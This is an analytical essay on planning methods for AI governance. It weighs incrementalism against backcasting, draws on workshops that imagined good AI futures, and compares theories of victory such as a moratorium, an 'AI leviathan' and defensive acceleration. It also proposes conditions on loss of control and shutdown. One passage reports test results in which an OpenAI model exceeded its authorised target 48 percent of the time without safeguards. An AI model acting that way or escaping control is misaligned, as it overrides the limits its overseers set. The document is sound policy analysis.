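The American political scientist Charles Lindblom made a case for working forward in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He argued that officials can't follow the textbook method of ranking their goals, listing every option and predicting all the consequences. In practice they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. Lindblom thought this was sensible because officials know most about policies close to those they have tried, can agree on a measure without agreeing on its purpose, and can correct a small mistake quickly.

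The Israeli scholar Yehezkel Dror replied in 1964, in *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?*, that small steps work only if present policies are broadly satisfactory and both the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same from year to year. When AI changes fast, experience with last year's models is a poor guide to next year's, and tests or safeguards that worked may stop working. The speed of AI therefore undermines one of the best-known reasons for working forward in small steps, although it is also cited as a reason for working forward. Lindblom later answered that small steps can add up to a large change if people take them quickly enough. A company can change its rules that way, but it is much harder to do with legislation.

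The British scholar David Collingridge offered a better guide for dealing with an unfamiliar technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people should try to keep the technology easy to change after it has spread, by preferring decisions whose mistakes would show up soon and cost little to fix. He didn't think better forecasting would solve the dilemma named after him, that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its harms.

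Collingridge's rule has definite implications for AI. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it as soon as someone discovers a serious fault, but it can't recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download. A hospital that keeps staff who can work without its AI system can switch the system off. The advantage in both cases is clear without a picture of 2050, so the rule protects against irreversible mistakes without a backcast.

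However, keeping things correctable is expensive, and nobody can do it for everything. The hospital has to pay for skills it rarely uses. A government with a limited budget has to choose which options to preserve, which requires some idea of what it might later want to achieve.

### Whether anyone can check the route

Dave Snowden's objection to backcasting is more about what can be known than about how fast things change. In a 2012 post for the Cynefin Co, he places backcasting in a tradition of defining an ideal end state and then trying to close the gap. He notes that backcasting, like forecasting, assumes a knowable chain of cause and effect. That assumption is reasonable in energy policy, where engineers can check the steps.

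For complex problems, Snowden prefers to start from the present. In another post, for Cognitive Edge, he recommends describing the current situation accurately, finding out what people can change and in which directions the system tends to move, and then experimenting. The planner keeps only a general sense of direction and may end up somewhere better than the original goal. He compares this to fly fishing, in which the angler knows roughly where the fish are and keeps trying different casts.

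Engineers and lawyers can check some of the steps toward safe advanced AI, such as whether inspectors could count the chips in a data centre or how long a licensing system would take to set up. It is less clear whether the central technical problem can be solved. Katzke quotes Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, in which the company prepared for three possibilities. In the pessimistic one, the safety problem has no solution.

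Tests of existing models don't settle the matter. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a great improvement in one kind of behaviour within a single generation, but nobody can calculate from it how a far more capable system would behave.

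Snowden's objection is therefore strong against any backcast that includes a step such as "researchers solve alignment by 2029". It is weaker against a backcast from a future where governments can stop a dangerous training run, since people already know a good deal about inspections, licences and chips. Not knowing how to solve alignment also limits adaptive planning. If a trigger is met and nobody knows how to make the model safe, the only response left is to stop, which is possible only if someone has arranged for it beforehand.

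### Dead ends

The third premise, that a path worked back from a distant goal soon goes out of date, is true of detailed paths. It is an objection to the path with specific dates that Geurs and van Wee want, but not to Åkerman's approach, which uses the image of 2050 mainly to judge present decisions about things that will still be standing then.

Åkerman and others who use backcasting worry that a series of small steps, each an improvement on the last, can still end somewhere from which the goal is out of reach. Lindblom admitted part of this when he wrote that officials who compare only policies close to the present one may overlook an excellent policy just because no earlier step led towards it.

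The KTH slides on Swedish transport give the example of high-speed rail. If traffic keeps growing, new lines would cut emissions by about 0.55 million tonnes a year, which is a reason to build them when the comparison is with the present trend. The lecturer answers "No and Yes" to whether they are a good idea for the climate, because the best solution would be for transport to stop growing. New lines are the second best, for a country that thinks this unrealistic, and they are very expensive. Comparing them only with the trend would hide the choice between building them and stopping the growth.

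AI has long-lived structures too. Suppose governments may one day want an agreement to limit large training runs, and inspectors could verify it only if the chips contained a device that reports how their owners use them. Designing and producing such chips would take years, and chips already in data centres would lack the device. If governments wait for a crisis before they consider an agreement, inspectors may have no way to verify it. Working back from the agreement would reveal this problem while the next chips were still being designed, without a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

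This use of backcasting depends on some agreement about what future people want. The Swedish researchers had one emissions target for all their images of 2050. With AI, one person may hope for a few closely supervised companies, and another for many freely available models that no company or state controls. A reporting device in every chip would help bring about the first future but could obstruct the second. Planners can still work back from both futures and look for decisions that would rule out either one. Publishing a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus is probably such a decision, because nobody could recall the copies, and they would endanger a future with many free models too.

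## Whether the goal for AI can be stated

The Swedish energy researchers could work back from 2050 because they had a specific goal for that year, emissions of 1.15 tonnes of greenhouse gases per person. Anyone with the national statistics could later check whether Sweden had met it. The goals proposed for AI are seldom this specific. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and the Chinese government wants AI to stay under human control. Few people object to either aim, but neither has an amount or a date, so two people who accept both could disagree about whether the same future meets them.

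Climate policy began with an equally vague goal. In the 1992 climate convention, governments undertook to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, without deciding how much warming was dangerous. They did not agree on a limit of two degrees until 2010, 18 years later. Planners need not wait for every government to agree, since the Swedish researchers had already used that figure in 2007. But even Erdil expects full automation of work to take less than 18 years.

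### Three kinds of unclear goal

People may disagree about the goal. For example, some want AI companies to be closely supervised, while others want models to be freely available. Each side can describe its goal quite clearly, so more research won't settle the disagreement, but the two sides can bargain. The OECD's remark that forecasting suits controversial goals applies to this kind of disagreement.

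A goal may also be impossible to measure. Almost everyone wants to keep control of AI systems, but METR's reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk of losing control. A planner can choose something easier to measure, such as how often models misbehave in tests, but then people may improve the measure without improving control. *We can work it out*, by the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander (2024), gives an example from the Soviet Union, where planners judged factories by how much raw material they used. Sofas got bigger and chandeliers got heavier, until Khrushchev complained in 1957 that the chandeliers might pull themselves out of the ceiling.

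Finally, people may be unable to imagine the future they would want, and bargaining and better measurement don't solve this problem. A farmer in 1800 describing a good life in 2000 might have asked for enough food and children who survived. The farmer could not have described antibiotics or office work, and might have disliked much of modern life at first sight.

| Goal | Do people agree on it? | Can anyone measure it? | Can anyone picture it? |
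|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 tonnes of greenhouse gases per person by 2050 | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| No loss of control over AI | Largely | Not yet | Partly |
| A fair division of the gains from AI | No | Partly, through incomes | Partly |
| A flourishing society with AI far more capable than people | Hardly anyone has considered it | No | Barely |

### A workshop that started from 2045

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to backcast from a good future with AI. In June 2024, the American research organisation RAND and the Long Run Institute, which applies history to present decisions, brought twelve people together in Washington for seven hours. The group included business leaders, financiers, technologists, policy experts, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had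 some connection with one of the two organisers.

An earlier RAND backcast, Road to Zero, had brought together people who were already committed to ending traffic deaths in the United States. In the AI group, by contrast, the organisers found no consensus about what a good future with AI would be, and most participants had given it little thought. One day was too short to work it out, so the organisers supplied two imagined worlds of 2045.

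Young professionals in AI had written one of them, "Rising Choir", for a competition run by Existential Hope, a project that promotes positive visions of the future. In this world there are two humanoid robots for every person, and they do more than 95 percent of daily tasks. Everyone receives a basic income and a basic allowance of computing power. Billions of people help make decisions about everything from drinking fountains to treaties through V.O.I.C.E., an open-source AI tool that collects and combines their opinions.

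RAND staff wrote the other, "The Singularis", as a less decentralised counterpart. In it, people whose bodies and minds AI has enhanced live in harmony with people who chose not to be enhanced. AI systems allocate resources, and everyone works ten hours a week.

Each group took one world and had an hour to explain how it came about. The participants were to imagine that it was 2045 and they had written a bestseller about how AI had surprised everyone by making people flourish. They had to say what happened between 2025 and 2030, what followed, and which surprises helped or got in the way. A journalist who covers AI then interviewed a member of each group as if the book had just come out.

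Over lunch, staff from the Long Run Institute presented three historical cases: machines that replaced workers; the slow spread of technologies such as electricity, along with the stock market bubbles that came with new inventions; and the monopolies of the late 19th and early 20th centuries. The groups then reworked their accounts.

| World | Morning | Afternoon, after the history |
|---|---|---|
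| Rising Choir | Mostly doubts: whether V.O.I.C.E. would give weight to expert knowledge, whether countries with different laws would share one system, and whether the economy could grow so fast while populations shrink | Distrust of central institutions, perhaps after a political or economic shock, leads people to govern themselves in decentralised ways. The group noted that this could also end badly |
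| The Singularis | A route through medicine: patients ask for AI implants to treat chronic illness, regulators approve them, and the implants come to exceed normal human abilities. Doubts about who would get them, and whether people want so little work | A call for more flexible regulation, and a warning that large companies may use fears about AI to obtain licensing rules that protect them. Concern that governments and universities lack expertise |

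In the closing discussion, many participants expected AI to concentrate economic power and doubted that the government could regulate it well. They discussed new approaches to antitrust, treating AI services as utilities, and cooperation among many countries instead of deals between two.

Some of the morning's doubts were reasonable. In Rising Choir the world economy is 20 times larger in 2045. Growth from 2025 would have to average

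20^(1/20) − 1 = 16 percent

a year, about five times the usual rate. Only the medical route to the Singularis resembles a path worked back from its destination, and it has no dates like those that Geurs and van Wee gave Dutch ministers. The proposals at the end of the day need no robots or implants either. Someone who had never heard of the two worlds could have proposed them after looking at today's AI companies.

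Lempert and colleagues consider this partly a strength, because people with different utopias can still support the same near-term policies. But it also means that the utopias have little effect on which policies people choose. The organisers deliberately excluded existential risk, so the workshop mostly tested backcasting on questions of livelihoods and power. In Rising Choir, regulation and technical limits have kept anyone from building artificial general intelligence. The participants could take this as given, but a backcast about loss of control would have to explain how it happened.

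The organisers drew four lessons. Participants should write their own futures, even if this takes a second day. The futures should be more detailed and draw on data, especially about jobs, wealth and global power. A wider range of people should take part, including ordinary citizens and marginalised groups. And future organisers should test whether the history helps by giving it to only some workshops. Lempert and colleagues thought the history had broadened the discussion, but the afternoon groups had also had the whole morning to raise their objections.

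### Agreement until the first measures

A larger workshop let participants choose which future to plan for. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the workshop, which covered how freely developers should share AI models, data and software. Seventy-five people registered, more than half of them from universities. Groups of seven to nine pictured the world they wanted in ten years, worked out actions that could lead there, and then listed what researchers still needed to find out.

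The groups wanted similar futures, with shared prosperity, human rights, stronger communities, democratic control of AI, a say for people over their own data and a healthy environment. The actions they proposed were less compatible. Some participants proposed a "safe harbor" to protect developers of open models from legal penalties, while others wanted developers to be liable for foreseeable harm. One group wrote both that openness should be compulsory and that some systems should stay closed to protect marginalised communities.

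Smith and colleagues trace such conflicts to four unresolved questions: whether openness is valuable in itself or only for what it achieves, whether publishing more models matters more than helping people use them, whether openness should be compulsory, and whether openness is enough without good governance. Few participants argued openly, so the researchers mostly inferred these questions from proposals that could not easily coexist. The organisers had not asked for consensus, because pressure to agree can silence minority views.

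The agreement on the vision is weaker evidence than it looks, because the organisers invited people who already worked on open technology or on AI's effects on society, and because a phrase like "shared prosperity" can cover nearly any economic policy. Working back from the vision exposed disagreements that its wording had hidden. Backcasting is therefore useful when a goal is unclear, although it then produces a list of disputes rather than a plan.

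### Theories of victory

Planners can also aim only for a world that is safe from AI, without describing a good society. Convergence Analysis, the group for which Katzke wrote about scenarios, proposes this in a separate essay on theories of victory. "Theory of victory" is a military term for the conditions that count as winning and a broad strategy for reaching them. For AI, the end state is "existential security", in which the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that people can plan their future carefully. It must also keep their options open, so a safe but permanent tyranny would not count.

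The strategy has to be plausible, which rules out persuading every AI company to voluntarily stop at once. It also has to specify actions, so hoping for an unexpected technical barrier doesn't qualify. It should work across many scenarios, with different end states for different circumstances if necessary.

Convergence Analysis gives "negligible" a rough number: the expected time until failure should be several hundred or several thousand years. These are very different standards. If the risk is the same every year, an expected 500 years means a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe each year. Over a century the chance is

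1 − 0.998^100 = 18 percent

which hardly anyone would call negligible. With 5,000 years it is about 2 percent. The number makes the goal more precise, but nobody can yet measure a yearly risk this small.

The essay considers three end states. One is a moratorium, in which countries agree to stop AI development beyond some threshold and enforce the limit indefinitely. This would take tight control of computing and more international cooperation than the world has ever managed, and every country would have military and economic reasons to cheat.

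It would probably get harder over time, because better algorithms let people do more with the same computer. Suppose that training a dangerous system takes a million times as much computing as a home computer can supply, and that better algorithms cut this requirement by two thirds each year. A home computer would then be enough after

ln 1,000,000 / ln 3 = 12.6 years

These numbers are invented, and algorithms can't improve at that rate forever. But a moratorium that covers only data centres may gain years or decades, which is less than "indefinitely".

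The next end state is an "AI leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency that uses one, that could stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. The first country or company to develop such a system might impose it, or several might create it together. It would make enforcement easier, but any mistake in its design could become permanent. Nobody has explained in much detail who would build it or whose interests it would serve.

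The last is defensive acceleration, where developers prioritise technologies that protect people, so that defence stays ahead of attack. It requires no world authority and forgoes fewer of AI's benefits. However, companies can also earn money from technologies that are not defensive, and it is often hard to predict whether a technology will help attackers or defenders more.

### First steps that conflict

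Each end state requires different preparations, and a planner can find them by asking what would have to exist shortly before it.

| End state | What has to exist shortly before | What to begin now |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | A treaty among the leading countries and a way to detect secret training | Register data centres, develop chips that report their use, and negotiate with China |
| AI leviathan | One system far ahead of all others that reliably obeys its overseers | Bring researchers and computing together in one project, guard its models, and decide who will oversee it |
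| Defensive acceleration | Defences that improve faster than attacks | Pay for defensive research, give defenders new models first, and spread finished defences widely |

Some of these steps work against each other. If the American government gathers the best researchers in one project to get ahead of everyone else, China has less reason to trust an American offer of a treaty. A moratorium would stop the training of the stronger models that a leviathan or the defenders would need. Defensive acceleration benefits from having many independent groups with capable models, but a leviathan would have to restrict such groups.

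Other steps help with all three. Protecting models from theft is one, because a stolen model could escape a treaty's inspectors, give a leviathan a rival or arm an attacker. Convergence Analysis also suggests informing the public and strengthening the organisations that govern AI. It recommends preferring such shared steps, and committing to one end state, or a few compatible ones, only if there are too few shared steps.

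People can agree on an end state and still want opposite first steps, as happened with nuclear weapons. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted an international authority with sole control of atomic bombs. He thought the United States could use its temporary monopoly to insist that other countries disarm, even if that meant perhaps one or two short wars. Albert Einstein wanted a world government too, but he rejected preventive war because even a victory would leave Western Europe in ruins. He preferred to offer the Soviet Union a place in a federation and, if it refused, to wait. The American monopoly ended in 1949, and no world government was formed.

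### Popper's objection to blueprints

Russell was willing to accept wars for the sake of lasting peace. In *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 talk in Brussels, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that planning that starts from an ideal society tends to end in violence.

1. Utopian planners think that political action is rational only if they first settle the final goal and draw up a blueprint of the ideal society.
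2. Science can't determine which ideal is best, so disputes between blueprints resemble disputes between religions.
3. Building the ideal society takes a long time, and people's ideals change meanwhile. Steps already taken may lead away from the new ideal.
4. The planners can keep the goal fixed only by suppressing people who want a different one.

Popper recommended working against "concrete evils" such as poverty and disease instead. People can agree on these more easily, because they experience them or meet others who do. He did not object to ambitious goals as such, and thought it quite achievable to set up an international court and police force against war.

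The objection applies fully to anyone who would impose Rising Choir or the Singularis on the world, but hardly to the 12 people in Washington, who could not impose anything and worked with two worlds instead of one. They still ran into the problem Popper described, because they had no way to settle whether a ten-hour working week is a good thing.

Avoiding a catastrophe is the kind of goal Popper recommended. It is more like setting up a police force to prevent war than building an ideal society, because a goal such as "no engineered pandemics" doesn't prescribe how anyone should live.

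But Popper's reason for expecting agreement doesn't apply to AI. The data leaks in Japan were a concrete evil in Popper's sense, with millions of victims who could describe them. Nobody has lived through a permanent loss of control over AI, so there are no victims to persuade the doubters. People disagree about whether it will ever be possible, much as they disagree about ideals.

Popper also assumed that small reforms are safe to get wrong. *Ideal and Reality in Society*, a 1940 lecture reproduced in *Karl Popper on rewrites* by the blogger leontrolski (2022), defends changing one institution at a time because the damage from a mistake is then modest and easy to repair. Planners learn by trial and error, as engineers do when they improve a model before building the full machine. This method works well for an AI tool in a tax office, but it fails when nobody can survive or undo an error.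 Even a small decision, such as publishing one AI model, could conceivably be such an error.

The warning about violence is still relevant when the goal is only to avoid disaster, because the means may be dangerous. An AI leviathan would need power over everyone for a very long time, and its overseers would have strong reason to treat critics as a threat to human survival. An indefinite moratorium has a milder form of the same problem, because inspectors who had to supervise home computers would know a great deal about everyone's life.

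Alexander thinks that Popper presented a false choice between fixing single problems and rebuilding all of society. Some problems are so connected that solving one makes another worse, and planners should consider those problems together. Alexander compares a society to a climber who only walks uphill and may end up on a minor peak, where the climber would have to go down to reach the highest one. The risks from AI seem to be connected in this way. For instance, strict licensing might reduce harmful use but strengthen the few companies that could afford it.

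### Backcasting from principles

Backcasters had already met a version of Popper's problem in environmental planning. Holmberg and Robert answered it by working back from principles instead of from a picture of the future. Alliance-SSD's *Framework for Strategic Sustainable Development* gives four reasons for doing so. Large groups rarely agree on a detailed picture of the distant future. Technology and culture change, so it is unwise to commit to details early. It is hard to tell whether a particular picture is sustainable. And plans based on different pictures are hard to compare.

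The standard comparison is with chess. Checkmate is possible in a vast number of positions. A good player knows only what these positions have in common, which is enough to tell a good move from a bad one without choosing an exact final position at the start.

The researchers found their principles by identifying the basic mechanisms by which people damage nature and society, then putting a "not" in front of each. One principle is that a sustainable society does not keep increasing the concentration in nature of substances from the earth's crust, such as fossil carbon. This rules out many energy systems but lets people choose among wind power, nuclear power and using less energy.

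According to Alliance-SSD, each principle must be necessary for the goal, and together the principles must be sufficient. They must also be general enough for everyone involved and concrete enough to guide decisions, and they must not overlap. Saglietti and colleagues add that planners should separate ends from means. "No fossil carbon emissions" is an end, and switching from oil to biofuels is only one possible means.

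Holmberg and Robert also advise companies to start with investments that can serve as a base for later ones and that pay for themselves fairly soon. In AI, protecting models from theft might qualify, because it guards a company's trade secrets now and would support a treaty later.

This answers much of Popper's objection. People don't have to share an ideal, and they can change their minds about it without making the earlier steps useless, as long as they still accept the principles. But the comparison with chess is limited, because the rules of chess define checkmate and both players accept them before they play, whereas people would first have to agree on the principles for AI.

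### Three conditions for AI, worked back to the present

The same procedure can give a first set of conditions for AI. The main ways in which AI could do irreversible harm are that a system escapes control, that somebody uses one to kill on a vast scale, and that somebody uses one to take power permanently. Putting a "not" in front of each gives three conditions for any acceptable future:

1. No AI system that could do irreversible harm runs where people cannot stop it.
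2. Nobody can get from AI the help they would need to kill millions of people.
3. No person, company or government can use AI to make itself impossible to remove.

If the condition that people can stop a system has to hold from January 2030, then by that date its operator must be able to shut down every copy. No copies can be on computers the operator doesn't control. Some authority must be able to order a shutdown when the operator refuses. Hospitals, banks and power companies must also be able to manage without the system, or nobody will dare to give the order.

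The lead times are the same as before, except that the three years for essential services are a guess.

| What must be true by January 2030 | Means | Lead time | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators can shut down every copy, and have practised it | Company rule | 2 months | November 2029 |
| Developers do not publish models that people might need to stop | Amendment to an existing law | 1 year | January 2029 |
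| Essential services can run without the system | Staff training and backup systems | 3 years | January 2027 |
| An authority can order a shutdown | New law | 6.6 years | Mid-2023 |

The last row is the most useful. A new law that takes as long as the AI Act did would already be too late for 2030, so a government that accepts this condition has to find another way, such as amending its existing emergency powers. The work in hospitals and power companies would have to start within weeks, although nothing about today's models makes it look urgent. If the condition had to hold by January 2028, that work should have started in January 2025. The latest start dates are not a reason to wait, because AI may become dangerous before 2030.

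The conditions can conflict with each other. An official with the authority to shut down any AI system could disable a rival party's systems before an election, which could violate the condition about permanent power. Whoever drafts the emergency powers would therefore also have to include a safeguard from the start, such as quick review by a court.

Of the three theories of victory, a leviathan might satisfy the first two conditions, but it fails the third unless people can still remove whoever controls it. A moratorium could satisfy all three if its inspectors answer to someone. Defensive acceleration spreads power more widely, but does less to guarantee that anyone could stop an escaped system.

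These three conditions don't pass every test. They are reasonably general, but "irreversible harm" is not yet concrete enough for an engineer to use. Some people would also deny that the condition about stopping AI is necessary, because they would welcome machines as humanity's successors. The conditions are not sufficient for a good future either, since a world with mass unemployment and deep poverty could meet all of them.

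### Red lines, a prohibition and viatopia

Several public proposals for AI consist of prohibitions of the kind that backcasting from principles produces. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that nobody may use it for. The organisers' examples include AI controlling nuclear weapons and AI systems copying themselves without permission.

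The Call sets a deadline, which most AI goals lack, but it leaves governments to choose the red lines. In early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, the United States and China had still not put any in writing. A late agreement would still be useful, but a backcast from the deadline would have shown how little time there was to reach one.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Because the ban has conditions for ending it, it is easier to reconcile with Popper's point that aims change. Polls could measure public support fairly well. Scientific consensus is harder to measure, because someone has to decide which scientists count and whether 70 or 95 percent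 of them is enough. Regulators would also have to stop developers before they reached superintelligence, and nobody knows exactly where that point is.

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a more positive goal called "viatopia", an intermediate state from which good futures remain reachable. A society in viatopia would have avoided catastrophe, kept many options open and left people free to compare ideals and change their minds, without having settled what the best future is. This is close to Convergence Analysis's idea of existential security that preserves options, but MacAskill also wants society to be good at finding out what it should want, which safety and openness don't guarantee.

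Viatopia best suits goals that people can't yet imagine. The farmer of 1800 could have favoured free debate, better medicine and governments that voters can dismiss, all of which would have helped later generations to choose. But "reachable" is hard to measure, and keeping one option open can close another. For example, if parents enhance themselves like the Singularis, their children may have no practical way to compete without enhancement, but a ban would take the choice from the parents.

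None of these proposals sets an acceptable level of risk. Someone who thinks superintelligence would cure most diseases may accept a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, while others would refuse 0.01 percent. A red line that forbids systems with "unacceptable" risk leaves this disagreement unresolved. Regulators in other fields have had to choose a figure, and an AI regulator would have to choose one before engineers could design systems to meet it. The proposals also leave open who would decide whether a condition had been met.

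They also say little about how people should share the gains from AI. Two countries could both pass the tests for safety, because they respect every red line and their voters can still remove their governments, but share the gains very differently. In one, the owners of AI systems might pay high taxes and most people work ten hours a week, while in the other the owners keep nearly everything and people who have lost their jobs live on a small allowance. A planner who works on livelihoods therefore needs a further goal, and could begin with a concrete one of the kind Popper favoured, such as a minimum income for people whose employers replace them with AI. That goal has an amount and could have a date, and a finance ministry could check whether it had been met.
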